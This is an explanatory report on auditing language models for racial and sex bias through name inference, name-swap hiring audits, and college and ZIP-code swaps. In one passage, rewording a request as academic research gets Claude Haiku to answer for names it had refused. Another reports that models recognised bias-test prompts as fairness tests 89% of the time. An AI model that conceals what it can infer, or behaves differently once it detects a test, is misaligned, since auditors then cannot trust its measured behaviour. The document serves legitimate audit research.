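In a test on 17,998 North Carolina voters who reported being white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled 9,088, so its coverage was 50.5%. It was right for 89.3% of those it labeled (its conditional accuracy), so its total accuracy was 0.505 × 0.893 = 45.1%, or about 8,100 voters. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower conditional accuracy, 78.6%, but it labeled 90.7% of voters, so its total accuracy was 71.2%.

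Haiku was right for 89.3% of the voters it labeled, but those were mostly voters whose names were easy to classify. Pyethnicity, a conventional neural network trained on voter files, labeled everyone and was right for 78.5%. Its accuracy was 90.0% on the 9,088 voters Haiku labeled and 66.6% on the voters Haiku left unlabeled. On its own 9,088 most confident answers, pyethnicity was right for 94.1%.

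Haiku also answered much more often for some groups than for others, labeling 82% of Hispanic voters and 71% of Asian voters but only 33% of white voters and 25% of Black voters. It was right about roughly two thirds of those Black voters, or 17% of all Black voters in the sample. But when Haiku labeled someone Black, it was right 95.8% of the time. Someone worried about harm to individual applicants might care most about this last figure, because it means the model can identify some Black applicants with near certainty.

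Dropping the unlabeled people can also distort other results. White voters in the sample were an average of 4.3 years older than Black voters, but using Haiku's labels instead of recorded race raises the difference to 10.3 years. Most of the error arose because Haiku tended to answer "Unknown" for older Black voters. Pipal and colleagues note that this fits a pattern of distinctive first names being more common among younger people, though their study can't establish the cause.

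These results apply to one prompt, which described the voters as academic authors and, unlike Dasanaike's typical prompt, offered "Unknown" as an answer. Hosted models also change over time, so an auditor should test the version the employer uses, with and without an option to abstain.

### What a refusal or "Unknown" can hide

In the full sample of 19,998 voters, which included 2,000 from outside the four groups, Haiku refused to answer for 21% and answered "Unknown" for 29%. It may still have been able to infer race in these cases, because developers train models to refuse some requests of this kind, and a model can also abstain when it has a likely answer but not enough confidence in it.

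In a test on 2,000 voters, adding the county to the full name reduced Haiku's coverage from 53.8% to 31.1%, even though the county makes race easier to infer and slightly improved Gemini's accuracy. Haiku may have answered less often because the county made the request look more like a question about an identifiable person.

Rewording the request can show whether the model was holding back a usable answer. Pipal and colleagues tested this by asking for the gender of 200 Chinese given names that many men and women share, written in Pinyin, the standard spelling in Latin letters. With the original prompt, Haiku labeled 8% of the names and got 94% of those right, or about 15 names. With a message that described research on Chinese scholarly publishing, it labeled 67% and got 75% of those right, or about 100 names. If Haiku kept its original answers, about 85 of the 118 new ones were correct,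 compared with 59 expected by chance, so it could infer gender better than chance for names it had first marked "Unknown".

In another version, the question was which gender each name is more commonly associated with. Haiku then answered for every name but was right for only 55%. An auditor who used only that wording would have concluded that Haiku was close to guessing.

Rewording recovered much less for race. On 200 North Carolina voters, a message about academic research raised Haiku's coverage from 50% to 82% but lowered its conditional accuracy from 80% to 61%. By the same arithmetic, only about 20 of the 64 new answers were correct, little better than a random choice among four groups. Many of those names may have been hard for the model, or the new wording may have led it to answer carelessly, and a test on 200 people can't show which.

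Refusals also carry information about race. Haiku left 75% of Black voters unlabeled but only 18% of Hispanic voters, so a missing label raises the odds that a voter is Black rather than Hispanic. Pipal and colleagues used each model's responses, including refusals, to update BISG estimates, which on their own were right for 74.1% of voters. Accuracy rose to at least 77.9% with each of the three models they tested, including Haiku.

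If a model still abstains under several wordings, the auditor can remove the "Unknown" option or compare the probabilities of the category words, if the provider reveals them. Swap audits and probes can reveal more, because neither requires the model to state the attribute.

### Inferring from a name or remembering a person

A model can correctly identify a person's attribute because it infers the attribute from their name or because its training data described that person. Most job applicants are not public figures, so inference from the name is usually the bigger concern.

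*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) introduces LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe), a tool that lets people check what a model associates with their name. The tool gives the model a sentence whose last word is cut off, such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho", and tells it to return only the corrected last word. For each trait, it tries up to five phrasings, testing each one with the first two letters of the true answer and with 20 random pairs of letters. It then ranks the completions by frequency and probability, adjusting for what the model returns for "this person".

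The researchers first tested eight models on 100 famous people and 100 invented names. Most of the models were much more confident about the famous people. GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave famous people's dates of birth with a precision of at least 83%. A model may be able to infer the decade of birth from a first name, but not the exact date, so these answers must come largely from memory.

Then 303 residents of the European Union tested GPT-4o on their own names, choosing which traits to check. GPT-4o was right at least 60% of the time for 11 of the 50 traits, including sex or gender (94%), sexual orientation (about 83%) and native language (about 77%). The 11 also include the number of people the participant had killed, which GPT-4o got right for seven of the eight who asked, but zero is a safe guess for anybody. "Heterosexual" is also right for most people, so the high score for sexual orientation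 doesn't necessarily mean that names reveal it.

Staufer and Morehouse argue that such guessing can't easily explain all the results, because GPT-4o also did well on less common traits such as blue eyes. But the tool's design could also explain that success. It always supplies the first two letters of the true answer, and each random pair contains at least one vowel, so "bl" appears for a blue-eyed participant but "br", for brown, never does. The adjustment for "this person" should reduce this advantage but may not remove it. LMP2's scores are therefore weaker evidence about names than the voter tests, where the model saw the same list of categories for everyone.

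The comparisons between participants are more useful. GPT-4o was right for 50.3% of traits when participants thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and for 28.4% when they didn't, which fits inference from the name. It was also right more often for traits that participants had seen or put online (60.8% against 32.2%). This could reflect memory, or it could be because people often share traits online that a name already suggests, such as sex. Occupation is a better test of memory. Of the 30 participants who checked it, 25 said that it was online, and GPT-4o got only two right. It gave the correct date of birth for about 4% of those who checked. These results show little sign that it remembered the participants.

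A follow-up paper by Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, stresses that a correct answer alone can't show whether the model remembered a record, inferred the trait from cues or relied on what is common in the population. To rule out memorized records, an auditor can use invented names, but these have no true race to score against and show only which race the model associates with the name. Answers about people who entered the records after the model's training ended can be scored. Pipal and colleagues found that Haiku's accuracy was only 1.1 points lower for 675 voters who had registered after its training cutoff, with a margin of error that included zero, though those voters could still appear elsewhere in the training data. Dasanaike offers a similar check by comparing states. Gemini scored almost the same in North Carolina, whose voter file is freely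 available online, as in Florida, whose file is not.

Memorization is a more serious problem for Dasanaike's most striking result. Gemini correctly classified 129 of 130 members of India's parliament as Scheduled Caste or Scheduled Tribe from their names alone. But they all hold seats legally reserved for one group or the other, and their names and constituencies are public, so Gemini could have memorized which group each member belongs to. The land records from Bihar are therefore a better guide to what it would infer about an unknown applicant.

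## Swapping names in applications and requests

A model that can infer race or sex from a name may still not use either when it makes decisions. A name audit tests whether it does by applying the swap audit described earlier to names, with enough names and documents to distinguish a pattern from chance.

Social scientists used the method on human employers long before language models existed. In the best-known experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. They gave some a distinctively white name, such as Emily or Greg, and others a distinctively Black one, such as Lakisha or Jamal. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points over the 6.5% rate for Black names. A later experiment by Kline, Rose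 and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 1.6 points within employers.

An auditor can send a language model every application under every name, because the model normally keeps no memory between separate requests. A human employer, by contrast, might notice receiving the same résumé under two names.

### Running a name audit

The auditor first needs names that strongly suggest one group. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues took 100,000 names from North Carolina's voter file and trained a classifier to estimate race and sex from them. For each combination of race and sex, they kept the twenty full names that scored highest. They then asked the models they were auditing to identify each applicant's race and sex. In most cases, the answers matched the intended group more than 90%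 of the time.

The rest of the file has to stay the same, except for details that could contradict the new name. Gaebler and colleagues also changed titles and pronouns, removed mentions of husbands and wives, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, chosen at random. An auditor of the Atlanta employer would have to replace Spelman too, because a man with a degree from a women's college would look like a mistake.

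Suppose that auditor has 400 applications and sends each to the model twice, once with a white name and once with a Black one. In this invented result, the model invites both versions of 180 applications and neither version of 190. It invites only the white-named version of 20 and only the Black-named version of 10. The invitation rates are therefore 50% and 47.5%. With $b = 20$, $c = 10$ and $n = 400$,

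$$\text{gap} = \frac{b - c}{n} = 2.5\%, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b - c)^2/n}}{n} \approx 1.4\%.$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 5.2 percentage points, about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. An audit of this size is too small to distinguish a gap like the one Kline and colleagues found from no gap. Gao and colleagues used 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5 invited only the white-named version in 953 pairs and only the Black-named version in 443, a gap of 2.12 points with a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43.

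The formula treats the pairs as independent. If all 400 used the same two names, adding more applications would narrow the interval but wouldn't show whether the model treats other Black and white names as it treats those two. The auditor should therefore use many names and check whether the gap remains when any one of them is left out.

Models can also change their answers when nothing in the request changes. In the example, changing the name altered the outcome for 7.5% of applications. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a clinical system that changed its action in 8.7% of pairs of identical requests, so the 7.5% figure alone is not evidence that names matter. Random changes should favor each group about equally, though, so they make the gap between groups harder to detect but don't create one.

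Auditors who make many comparisons will find some gaps by chance. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons of how models would treat the pain of patients who differed only in race and sex. Even if no real differences existed, about 69 comparisons would have been significant at the usual 5% level. No differences remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. But a smaller part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions, so finding no gap there is only weak evidence that none exists.

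### What audits of hiring have found

Gaebler and colleagues obtained real applications for teaching jobs from a Texas school district through a public records request. They made eight versions of each of 801 applications, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. Eight models rated the candidate in each version from 1 to 5, based on the résumé and interview transcript.

The models generally rated women above men, and Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates above white ones, by about a fifth of a standard deviation or less. The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the prompt, told the model to follow EEOC guidelines, or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), suggests that the gaps come from training meant to correct bias.

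An, Huang and colleagues, in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025), also found that models favor women, but many of the models they tested gave Black men lower scores. They generated about 361,000 résumés, rather than matched pairs, by drawing work history, education and skills at random from real résumés and assigning each a random name. With so many résumés, the groups' qualifications are nearly equal on average. Five models scored the résumés from 0 to 100, and the gaps amounted to differences of about 1 to 3 percentage points in the chance of being hired.

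An earlier version, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), reports that GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher than white men, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. With a hiring cutoff of 80, about 35% of candidates would be hired. A Black man's chance would be 1.4 percentage points lower than a similar white man's, and a Black woman's would be 1.7 higher.

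Comparing candidates by race alone would have hidden most of the opposite racial gaps among men and women. Averaged over both sexes, Black candidates scored only 0.07 points below white candidates, because Black women's advantage over white women offset about half of Black men's disadvantage relative to white men.

Gao and colleagues asked 14 models whether to invite candidates to a phone screen, using real job ads and matched profiles. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favored white names by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. Of the 13 later models, none significantly favored white names and nine significantly favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Seven of those nine results remained significant after a correction for the number of models. Most of the later models also favored women, including Claude 3 Haiku by 5.8 points.

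The most careful audit of recent models found no clear gap in either direction. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. They used 12 invented files for each of hiring, lending and emergency triage, and 40 names, five for each combination of four races and two sexes. The models rated single files from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four.

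None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black-named candidates 0.2 percentage points less often, against a base rate of 56%. The interval ran from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. The models rated these candidates 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, a difference that was barely significant before correction.

Vohra and Ravikiran also added artificial gaps to the triage rankings to check that their method could detect bias. The method measured an injected gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but its estimates for gaps of 0.10 or less did not differ reliably from zero. The advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any race effect they measured in the rankings.

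Ranking otherwise identical files side by side was uninformative because the models gave every candidate the same rank, whether the files differed in race or only in a hobby. When the researchers later showed the models these requests and asked what they were for, the models identified them as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time. The ranking results therefore come from groups in which the candidates' qualifications also varied, with each race appearing equally often at each level of quality. The models described these mixed-quality requests as fairness tests without being asked only 2% of the time.

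These results cover short prompts, mostly with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. An employer's system may use longer instructions or let the model reason first.

### Why the results conflict

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal they found to changes in how developers train models. This could explain part of the disagreement between studies, but the older GPT-3.5 appears in three of these audits, with different results:

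| Audit | Task for GPT-3.5 | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate real teaching applications from 1 to 5 | Minority candidates higher | Women higher |
| An and colleagues | Score random résumés from 0 to 100 | Black women higher than white women, Black men lower than white men | Women higher |
| Gao and colleagues | Say yes or no to a phone screen | White names favored | Men favored |

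Differences between OpenAI's versions of GPT-3.5 can't explain every conflict between audits. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé-screening audits of the same version, one of which found extensive gender and racial bias while the other found neither.

The gap probably depends on how selective the decision is. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of candidates, so a gap could arise only from the few it rejected. An and colleagues used a cutoff of 80, which about 35% of candidates passed, so the gap there depends on much stronger candidates. If a model favored women among strong candidates and men among weak ones, each audit would find only one of these preferences.

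GPT-4o-mini shows a similar conflict between invitations and pay. Gao and colleagues found that it invited women 1.9 percentage points more often than men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), it estimated salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, and its estimates averaged $899 higher for men. All five models in the study gave men higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the male versions also used words like "decisive" where the female ones used words like "empathetic". In a follow-up on 300 résumés with identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when it described a senior HR expert.

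Some systems compare résumés with a job description numerically instead of judging them in words. Wilson and Caliskan tested such models in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) and found that they significantly favored white names in 85.1% of tests and women's names in 11.1%. Training a chatbot to avoid biased answers would not necessarily affect such a system.

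Rewording the instructions in the prompt made little difference in studies by Gaebler and colleagues and by Vohra and Ravikiran. Adding realistic details about the employer may matter more. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favor of Black and female candidates when they added such details.

An audit's design can also create a gap. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, applications with Black names seemed to lose 0.32 rating points under reworded instructions. The Black-named applications in that test happened to be weaker, averaging 2.96 under the original wording against 3.39 for the white-named applications. Comparing the same applications under both wordings reduced the difference to 0.01.

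### What else changes with the name

Suppose an audit uses many names on matched files and still finds a gap between Black and white names. The model is responding to something about the names, but not necessarily to race. A name also suggests education, income and citizenship, as Keita and colleagues note. If the Black names on the list sound more working-class than the white ones, a model that marks down working-class applicants will appear to mark down Black applicants. Adding more names from the same list won't help, because the whole list is skewed in the same way.

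*AgentFairBench (2026)*, the source of the files Vohra and Ravikiran used, acknowledges this problem and calls its names a deliberately coarse proxy. Names can also suggest age and religion. For example, Jamal is common among Muslims of many nationalities, and a name fashionable in the 1950s suggests an older applicant.

Other differences come from properties of the name that have nothing to do with the person. Wilson and Caliskan found that how often a name appears in text affects which résumés their models select. The number of tokens in a name can also affect the results.

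*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval (2026)* shows that changing names can alter a ranking even when no group is favored. The experiment gave 50 invented candidates the same name, then switched them all to another name. Because the candidates always shared a name, none could gain from belonging to a favored race, yet the top candidate changed in 45.5% of trials. An auditor who saw one candidate lose first place after a name change could easily have mistaken this for discrimination.

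Names can also affect how a model summarizes résumés for a later decision. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analyzed nearly a million summaries and found that the facts stayed largely stable across names. The evaluative language varied slightly, mostly at the extremes. This variation made simulated hiring decisions less stable but didn't consistently favor one group. An audit that compares only group averages could miss this variation.

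Comparing names within a group helps separate these explanations. If replacing one white name with another changes scores as much as replacing a white name with a Black one, race is probably not the main cause. Auditors can also match names on frequency and token count, and compare white names that suggest different social classes. These methods don't completely isolate race, because in the United States a name's associations with race and class are connected.

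### Names and other cues in chatbot requests

A chatbot can also treat its own users differently depending on their names. ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later conversations. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) studied the effect for OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They took the opening messages of real conversations, including 1.1 million from paying users, and generated answers as if the user had a different name.

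Another language model, which was not told which user had received which answer, then compared pairs of answers and rated whether the difference matched a harmful stereotype. Some differences match a stereotype by chance. One request asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the chatbot used each meaning half the time for everyone, a woman would get education and a man engineering in 25% of pairs, and the reverse would happen in another 25%. The researchers therefore subtracted the reverse rate from the stereotyped rate, which gives zero in this case.

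The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models on a random sample of requests. It was highest in open-ended tasks, and exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 wrote stories. Answer quality did not differ significantly by sex or race. Across four models and several tasks, bias was 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning than before. The findings on race are less certain, because the model that compared the answers agreed less with human raters on race. Outsiders can't repeat the study exactly, since the conversations are private.

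Users may reveal their race through cues other than their names. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether four kinds of cue lead to the same conclusions: first names, African American English, earlier conversations, and explicit statements such as "User is a Black male". It covers 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice sent to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

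For each request, they measured how much a cue changed the answer compared with no cue, then checked whether different cues for the same race changed the answers to the same requests. A correlation of 1 means that two cues had the same pattern of effects across requests, and 0 means their effects were unrelated.

| Cues compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
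| Earlier conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

The agreement between name lists is weak evidence that they measure race equally well. The effects of Black names also had a correlation of about 0.99 with the effects of white names, so most of what the lists have in common seems to be the effect of giving the model any name at all.

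The size and direction of the gap between Black and white users depended on the cue. Tonneau and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and topic. In eight of them, the model appeared to favor Black users under at least one cue and white users under another, with non-overlapping confidence intervals. A single cue pointed the opposite way from most of the others in about 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. This was rare for names but common for dialect and earlier conversations.

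One reason is that some cues barely suggest race to the model. When asked to choose between Black, white and unknown, GPT-5.2 identified 99% of Black users from explicit statements but only 9% to 36% from first names, depending on the list. If a model doesn't infer race from the names in an audit, finding no gap is poor evidence about how it treats people whose race it does infer. This is less of a concern for the study by Gaebler and colleagues, because the models usually recognized the race suggested by the full names it used.

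A cue can also affect a model's answers without leading the model to identify the user's race. OLMo 2 never identified users as Black from their dialect, yet its answers differed more between that dialect and standard English than any other model's did. Dialect changes the wording of the whole request, so the model may have responded to the grammar alone.

A gap across many well-matched names is good evidence that a model responds to those names in that task. It can't show which association is responsible, or how the model would treat Imani Washington if her name were hidden and only the mention of Spelman revealed her race. Finding no gap also can't show how the model would respond to other cues. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that people actually use and reporting the result for each, because an average could hide gaps in opposite directions.

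## Swapping schools and ZIP codes, and checking the stated reasons

An employer learns almost nothing from a name about how well someone would do a job, so any effect of changing the name is suspect. Schools and addresses are harder to audit because they also carry information that could reasonably affect a decision. Suppose the auditor of the Atlanta employer hides Imani Washington's name and changes her college from Spelman to Georgia Tech. If the model is then more likely to recommend an interview, it may have been marking her down for being Black or a woman, or it may rate Georgia Tech's training in statistics more highly, which an employer hiring a credit analyst could defend. Similarly, changing the ZIP code in a mortgage application also changes the likely value of the house.

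The auditor therefore needs pairs that differ in the protected attribute and match on whatever else bears on the decision. Some pairs come close, such as Spelman and Morehouse, a historically Black men's college also in Atlanta. Switching from Spelman to Morehouse changes the applicant's sex but keeps race and city the same. Race is harder to isolate, since no two colleges differ only in the race of their students. An auditor can average over thousands of names, but the United States has only about a hundred historically Black colleges, and a model may have its own associations with each.

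### Schools in real hiring and lending

Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that it had been building since 2014 to score résumés from one to five stars, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. According to Dastin's sources, the software had learned to penalize résumés that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to downgrade graduates of two all-women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but the sources said this was no guarantee against other forms of discrimination. The software also favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed".

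Lenders have used school data too. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, ran a swap audit on Upstart, the lending company where Sharma works. The group applied for dozens of loans as a 24-year-old financial analyst in New York earning $50,000, changing only his college (KPBS, 2020). In *New Report Finds Educational Redlining Penalizes Borrowers Who Attended Community Colleges*, the group says that a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would pay $3,499 more over a five-year loan than a graduate of New York University (NYU). Upstart called the report "inaccurate and misleading" (WDKX, *New report claims Black and Latinx students pay more for student loans*).

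If the figures are right, the college affected the price. We can't conclude from them that race affected it, because Howard and NYU also differ in their graduates' earnings and in many other ways that a lender might consider.

The student lender Earnest used a measure with a clearer connection to lending. Until September 2017, its model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate, a government figure for how often a college's former students default. In the settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts attorney general alleges that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalized than white applicants. The model was a simple scorecard whose variables and weights were chosen by people, so the alleged harm didn't require software to infer race.

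The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Earnest in July 2025, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and denied breaking the law. It may no longer use a college's default rate or rank in any model. A college's default rate may well help predict whether a borrower will repay, but whether that would justify using it is a separate question from whether using it harms one group more.

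### A résumé audit with a realistic employer

Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested names and colleges on the same résumés in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took 111 real résumés from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a one-line reminder of the law to a long statement of fairness principles.

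With a short prompt, the racial gaps averaged 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, all seven models they tested favored Black candidates over white ones, by 2 to 12 points. The models also tended to favor women over men, usually by a smaller margin.

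The table averages the published results for the four open models over the four instructions. A positive gap means the models favored Black candidates. The last column comes from a test that used colleges instead of names.

| Model | Accepted, short prompt | Accepted, Meta's details | Name gap, short prompt | Name gap, Meta's details | College gap, Meta's details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 80% | 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
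| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 83% | 0.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | 54% | −0.7 | 10.3 | 7.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 40% | 2.0 | 11.6 | 7.6 |

Meta's description may have increased the gaps partly by making the models more selective. The two largest gaps appeared in the two models that accepted only about half of the candidates when given Meta's details. This fits the earlier suggestion that gaps depend on selectivity, so an auditor should set the acceptance rate near the employer's real one.

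The commercial models' preferences also varied with the prompt. When they had to answer only yes or no, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o favored Black candidates by 7 to 9 points. When the prompt asked for a sentence or two of reasoning first, the gap fell to between 0 and 4 points for Gemini, GPT-4o and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It rose to between 5 and 8 points when the prompt also said to accept only roughly the top 10% of candidates.

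Meta's careers page includes language about diversity, which might have encouraged the models to favor minorities. But the gaps were about as large when Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages. They also found gaps in the same direction with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir.

These models were from 2024 and 2025. In the audit described in the previous section, Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear gap in 2026 models, but they used short prompts. Neither study shows whether newer models would also pass with a real employer's materials in the prompt.

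### Colleges in place of names

For the college test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added one line to each résumé describing the candidate as an active member of a college's "Alumni Tech Network". They paired each of two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, with a college in the same city that has mostly white students. Howard's match was Georgetown, in Washington, and Morehouse's was Emory, in Atlanta. They considered all four broadly comparable in academic standing.

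All four open models favored candidates from Howard and Morehouse, by an average of 2.4 to 7.6 points. The models ranked in nearly the same order as in the name audit. Removing names from these résumés would therefore not have removed the gap.

Prestige probably can't explain this result, because US college rankings usually place Georgetown and Emory well above Howard and Morehouse. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which prestige strongly affected models' decisions, including a hiring study where bias about education persisted in models with little bias about race or sex. But here, a model that rewarded prestige would have favored the mostly white colleges, so prestige may have made the racial gap look smaller than it was.

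Sex is also a confound. Emory admits both sexes, but Morehouse admits only men, according to the court order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, a lawsuit by a Morehouse graduate over hiring software. Because the models tended to favor women, this difference would also have counted against Morehouse. The published results combine the two pairs, so they don't show whether Howard had a larger advantage than Morehouse.

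The college gap could also have explanations other than race. A model may treat membership in a Black alumni network as evidence of community work, or it may associate Howard with technology recruitment programs. Karvonen and Marks concede that they can't definitively isolate race. They respond that they learned a direction for race from a separate set of invented scenarios, and that neutralizing it inside the models cut the college gap to about 2 points or less. So whatever influenced the decisions overlapped with what separates Black from white people in those scenarios. This is good evidence against an explanation based only on the colleges' academic reputations, but weaker evidence against explanations based on class, because names and colleges could both suggest class as well as race.

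A lending experiment found gaps in the opposite direction. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) gave five open models 197 simulated mortgage applications, with realistic incomes, debts and credit scores, and asked what interest rate to offer. They first stated whether the applicant was Black or white, then replaced race with a university, either Howard or Brigham Young, where fewer than 1% of students are Black.

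The table gives the average extra interest for the Black or Howard applicant in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and the share of applications in which the two versions got different rates.

| Model | Race stated: extra interest | Race stated: rates that differed | University: extra interest | University: rates that differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 22% | 4 | 7% |
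| Llama 3.1 70B | 32 | 17% | 16 | 14% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 14 | 23% | 1 | 11% |
| Command R | 23 | 35% | 12 | 51% |
| Command R+ | 16 | 42% | 12 | 26% |

Every model charged the Howard graduate more on average, though Mistral's gap was negligible. In three models, the gap exceeded the 6.5 basis points that an earlier study of real mortgages found between Black and white borrowers with similar finances.

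Brigham Young makes these results harder to interpret than those of the résumé test. About 99% of its students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and it is in Utah, while Howard is in Washington, D.C. A model could offer Brigham Young graduates lower rates because of a stereotype about religion and thrift. Command R changed its rate more often for a different university than for a different race, though by less on average, which suggests that the universities conveyed more than race.

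The two studies used different models, tasks and comparison colleges, so they don't show that models favor Howard graduates in hiring and penalize them in lending. An auditor should test the particular decision with several historically Black colleges and several predominantly white ones, including some Black colleges that outrank some of the white ones.

### The same symptoms in twelve ZIP codes

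The clearest test of addresses comes from medicine. In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described one patient to three models and asked each to choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. The patient had had a constant headache for two weeks, with blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. These symptoms can mean dangerous pressure inside the skull, so they warrant urgent attention in anyone. Wong changed only a sentence giving the patient's ZIP code.

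Wong chose six pairs of ZIP codes, each with a rich and a poor area in the same city or region. Median household income was 2.4 to 6.6 times as high in the richer area as in the poorer one. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 150 times for each ZIP code, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini answered 80 times.

| Model | Extra emergency referrals for the poorer ZIP codes | p-value | Pairs with more referrals for the poorer ZIP code |
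|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11.4 points | 0.00000014 | 6 of 6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.0 points | 0.03 | 2 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.1 points | 0.31 | 0 of 6 |

Gemini sent the patient to the emergency room 75.1% of the time with a poorer ZIP code and 63.7% with a richer one. The gap ranged from 7.3 points in Chicago to 16.0 in New York. When Wong repeated the test with less randomness in Gemini's answers, the gap was 11.9 points, and five of the six pairs differed in the same direction.

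Wong also counted how many pairs leaned the same way, because a pooled p-value can mislead here. As in a name audit that uses only two names, repeating the request doesn't show whether the result holds more widely. One or two of the twelve ZIP codes could have an effect for an unrelated reason, such as an unusual string of digits, and make the pooled result look significant. GPT-5.4-mini's result would pass the usual 5% test even though four of its six pairs showed no increase for the poorer area. If income had no effect and each pair were equally likely to lean either way, the chance of all six leaning toward the poorer ZIP code would be 1 in 64.

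The results for Claude and GPT are weak evidence that those models ignore ZIP codes. In a sample of this size, a difference of 0.1 points could reach a p-value of 0.31 only if Claude sent nearly everyone to the emergency room. The same calculation puts GPT's rate at about 98%. With so few patients sent elsewhere, the poorer ZIP codes could hardly have raised the rate, although the richer ones could have lowered it. In another part of the study, Claude's rate fell to 63% when the patient mentioned private insurance. A test with less alarming symptoms would leave room for the rate to rise or fall.

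A patient's ZIP code could also be a legitimate consideration, because someone in a poor area may have no regular doctor and the emergency room may be the only practical way to be seen soon. Wong accepts that this could justify a referral but points out that the patient never mentioned difficulty getting care. Limited access to care also doesn't explain why Gemini sent patients from the richer areas to the emergency room only 58% to 72% of the time, when anyone with these symptoms needs urgent attention.

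The study used only one set of symptoms, apart from a trial with abdominal symptoms that was uninformative because every answer was to go to the emergency room. It has one author, who has released the code and raw results. Its most important limitation for an audit of protected attributes is that it measured income but not race. The poorer ZIP codes may also have had more Black or Hispanic residents, and Wong did not control for this, so Gemini may have responded to race, income or both.

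Some models associate ZIP codes with race. In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) told seven models a home buyer's race and asked them to recommend ZIP codes. In each of four large US cities, and for each group of buyers (Black, Hispanic and white), at least one model tended to recommend areas where more residents shared the buyer's race. The study does not show that models would infer an applicant's race from an address.

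To separate race from income, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) built 8,373 pairs of neighborhoods with similar incomes and different racial makeups in *Hidden in the Reasons*. They took real mortgage applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and matched each area with a mostly white one in the same metropolitan region with a similar relative income. Four small open models then decided on each application twice, once with each area's details.

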